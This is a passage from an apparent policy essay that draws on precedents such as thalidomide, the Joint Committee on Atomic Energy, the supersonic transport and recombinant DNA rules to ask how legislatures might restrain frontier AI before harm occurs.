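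Congress acted after the harm in this case, but the law it passed has controlled drugs in advance ever since. Most of the victims were abroad, which shows that a legislature can learn from another country's disaster. An AI accident in Europe or Asia might similarly prompt Congress to act, especially since a bill like the FRONTIER Act is already written.

The comparison has limits. Thalidomide caused distinctive injuries, which doctors traced to a single product, and the company could stop selling it. If an AI system caused a disaster, investigators might argue for years about which model was responsible, and a company can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Learning from the first disaster also requires a society that can still pass laws afterward.

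### A committee that knew the secrets

In August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to deal with a technology that was secret, technical and dangerous. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes it as one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress.

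By law, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the programme, had to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". All bills on atomic energy went to the committee, and it saw secret data that other committees could not. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many nuclear weapons the military had, and where they were, only by joining the Joint Committee. The committee employed about 20 staff, while the law allowed most committees ten. From 1951, the agency had to submit certain plans to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave members a chance to block them. The Supreme Court ruled vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983.

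Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could influence decisions while officials were still making them, which legislators can't do with frontier AI. But they used this power mostly to speed the technology up. Observers credit the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with much of the civilian reactor programme. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied its first 15 years, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission". In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". By then Congress had already broken up the Atomic Energy Commission, which critics faulted for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and in 1977 it abolished the committee too.

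The secrecy that made the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy well informed also protected it from criticism. Other members of Congress knew little about atomic energy, usually saw one finished proposal instead of a choice between two, and nearly always followed the committee when it was united. Because their own representatives knew so little, voters could hardly judge atomic energy policy.

A new Senate committee on AI would probably have a similar problem, since the senators most eager to join might be enthusiasts for the technology or come from states where the companies are based. Reserving seats for members of other committees would not be enough to prevent this, since the Joint Committee regularly included members from Armed Services and Foreign Relations and still had this problem. Letting a second committee see the same evidence might work better.

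A legal right to information also does little if legislators don't use it. Congress gave its intelligence committees the same right in the same words, yet the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 called their oversight "dysfunctional". The Joint Committee's task was also easier in one respect, because it oversaw a government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Senate confirmed the agency's heads and Congress funded it, neither of which is true of OpenAI or Anthropic.

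### What these cases had that frontier AI lacks

| Technology | Who paid | Where government could refuse | Who did the work | Pace | What the rule applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic transport | Largely the government | Votes on funding | One main contractor | No finished prototype after eight years | One aircraft |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | Largely federal grants | City health powers | Two universities | Harvard's laboratory unfinished | Classes of experiment |
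| Embryo research in Britain | Public and private money | Licences, under the 1990 Act | Clinics and laboratories | Over 30 years to approach the limit | Embryos, by age |
| New drugs | Mostly companies | Federal approval | Many companies | Usually years of trials | One drug at a time |
| Atomic energy | At first the government | Government control, later licences | At first government sites | Years to build a reactor | Weapons, materials and reactors |
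| Frontier AI in the US | Mostly companies and investors | No federal licence | A few companies | Often months between models | Models with many uses |

The supersonic transport was much easier to stop than a private project would have been because it depended on public money. Its supporters needed a majority in both chambers each time they wanted more funding, so the Senate alone could end it. Frontier AI development, by contrast, continues unless Congress passes a law, and 51 senators, the number who voted to stop the aircraft, would be too few to end debate on such a bill.

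A licensing requirement stops a private project from going ahead until a regulator approves it. Since 1962 a US drug company has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. An official who is unsure can ask for more data, as the FDA's Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide in 1960. Congress could similarly require approval for AI, for example before a training run above a certain size. Frontier AI is easier to control in this respect than drugs were in 1962, because few companies can afford the largest runs, and these need enormous data centres, so an inspector would know roughly where to look.

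The pace of AI development is harder to change. Cambridge's board had four months to study an unfinished laboratory, and Parliament had six years to debate a limit that nobody could yet reach. A company might be using a frontier model internally before a similar board had finished its hearings. Legislators could require companies to wait for the board's decision, but they would have to pass that rule first.

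The rules in the other cases also applied to something fairly easy to define, such as an embryo's age or a particular drug. The same AI model can write letters and look for weaknesses in software, and its developer may not know all its abilities when training ends. Reviewing every use before approval would be slow, but reviewing only the known dangers could miss the most important one.

### What a few chosen cases can prove

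Three elected bodies restrained a technology before it had done the harm people feared. These cases show that legislatures can act early, but they reveal little about how often they do. If scientists gave early warnings about 100 technologies and legislatures acted in time on five, someone looking for examples of early action would find the same five as if there had been only ten warnings.

Successes are easier to find than failures because an early restraint leaves a dated vote or statute, whereas a legislature that ignores a warning often leaves no record of a decision. Leaded petrol is one of the better-known failures. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and health experts warned at the time about its effects on the public. The United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for ordinary cars until 1996.

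There may also be a bias in the other direction, because people don't remember disasters that a law prevented. This bias is probably smaller, since historians could still find the law. A fairer test would list early warnings without regard to what happened next, then count how many led to a law before the harm occurred.

Starting in 1977, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over several years to regulate recombinant DNA research nationwide, but none passed. Federal guidelines already existed, but they bound only researchers with federal funding, and enforcement was uneven. Early in 1977, scientists in San Francisco broke the guidelines by using genetic material that the government had not yet certified, and the public learned of it from a reporter that September. According to Cook-Deegan, people in Washington regarded a federal law as inevitable and argued only about what it would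 say.
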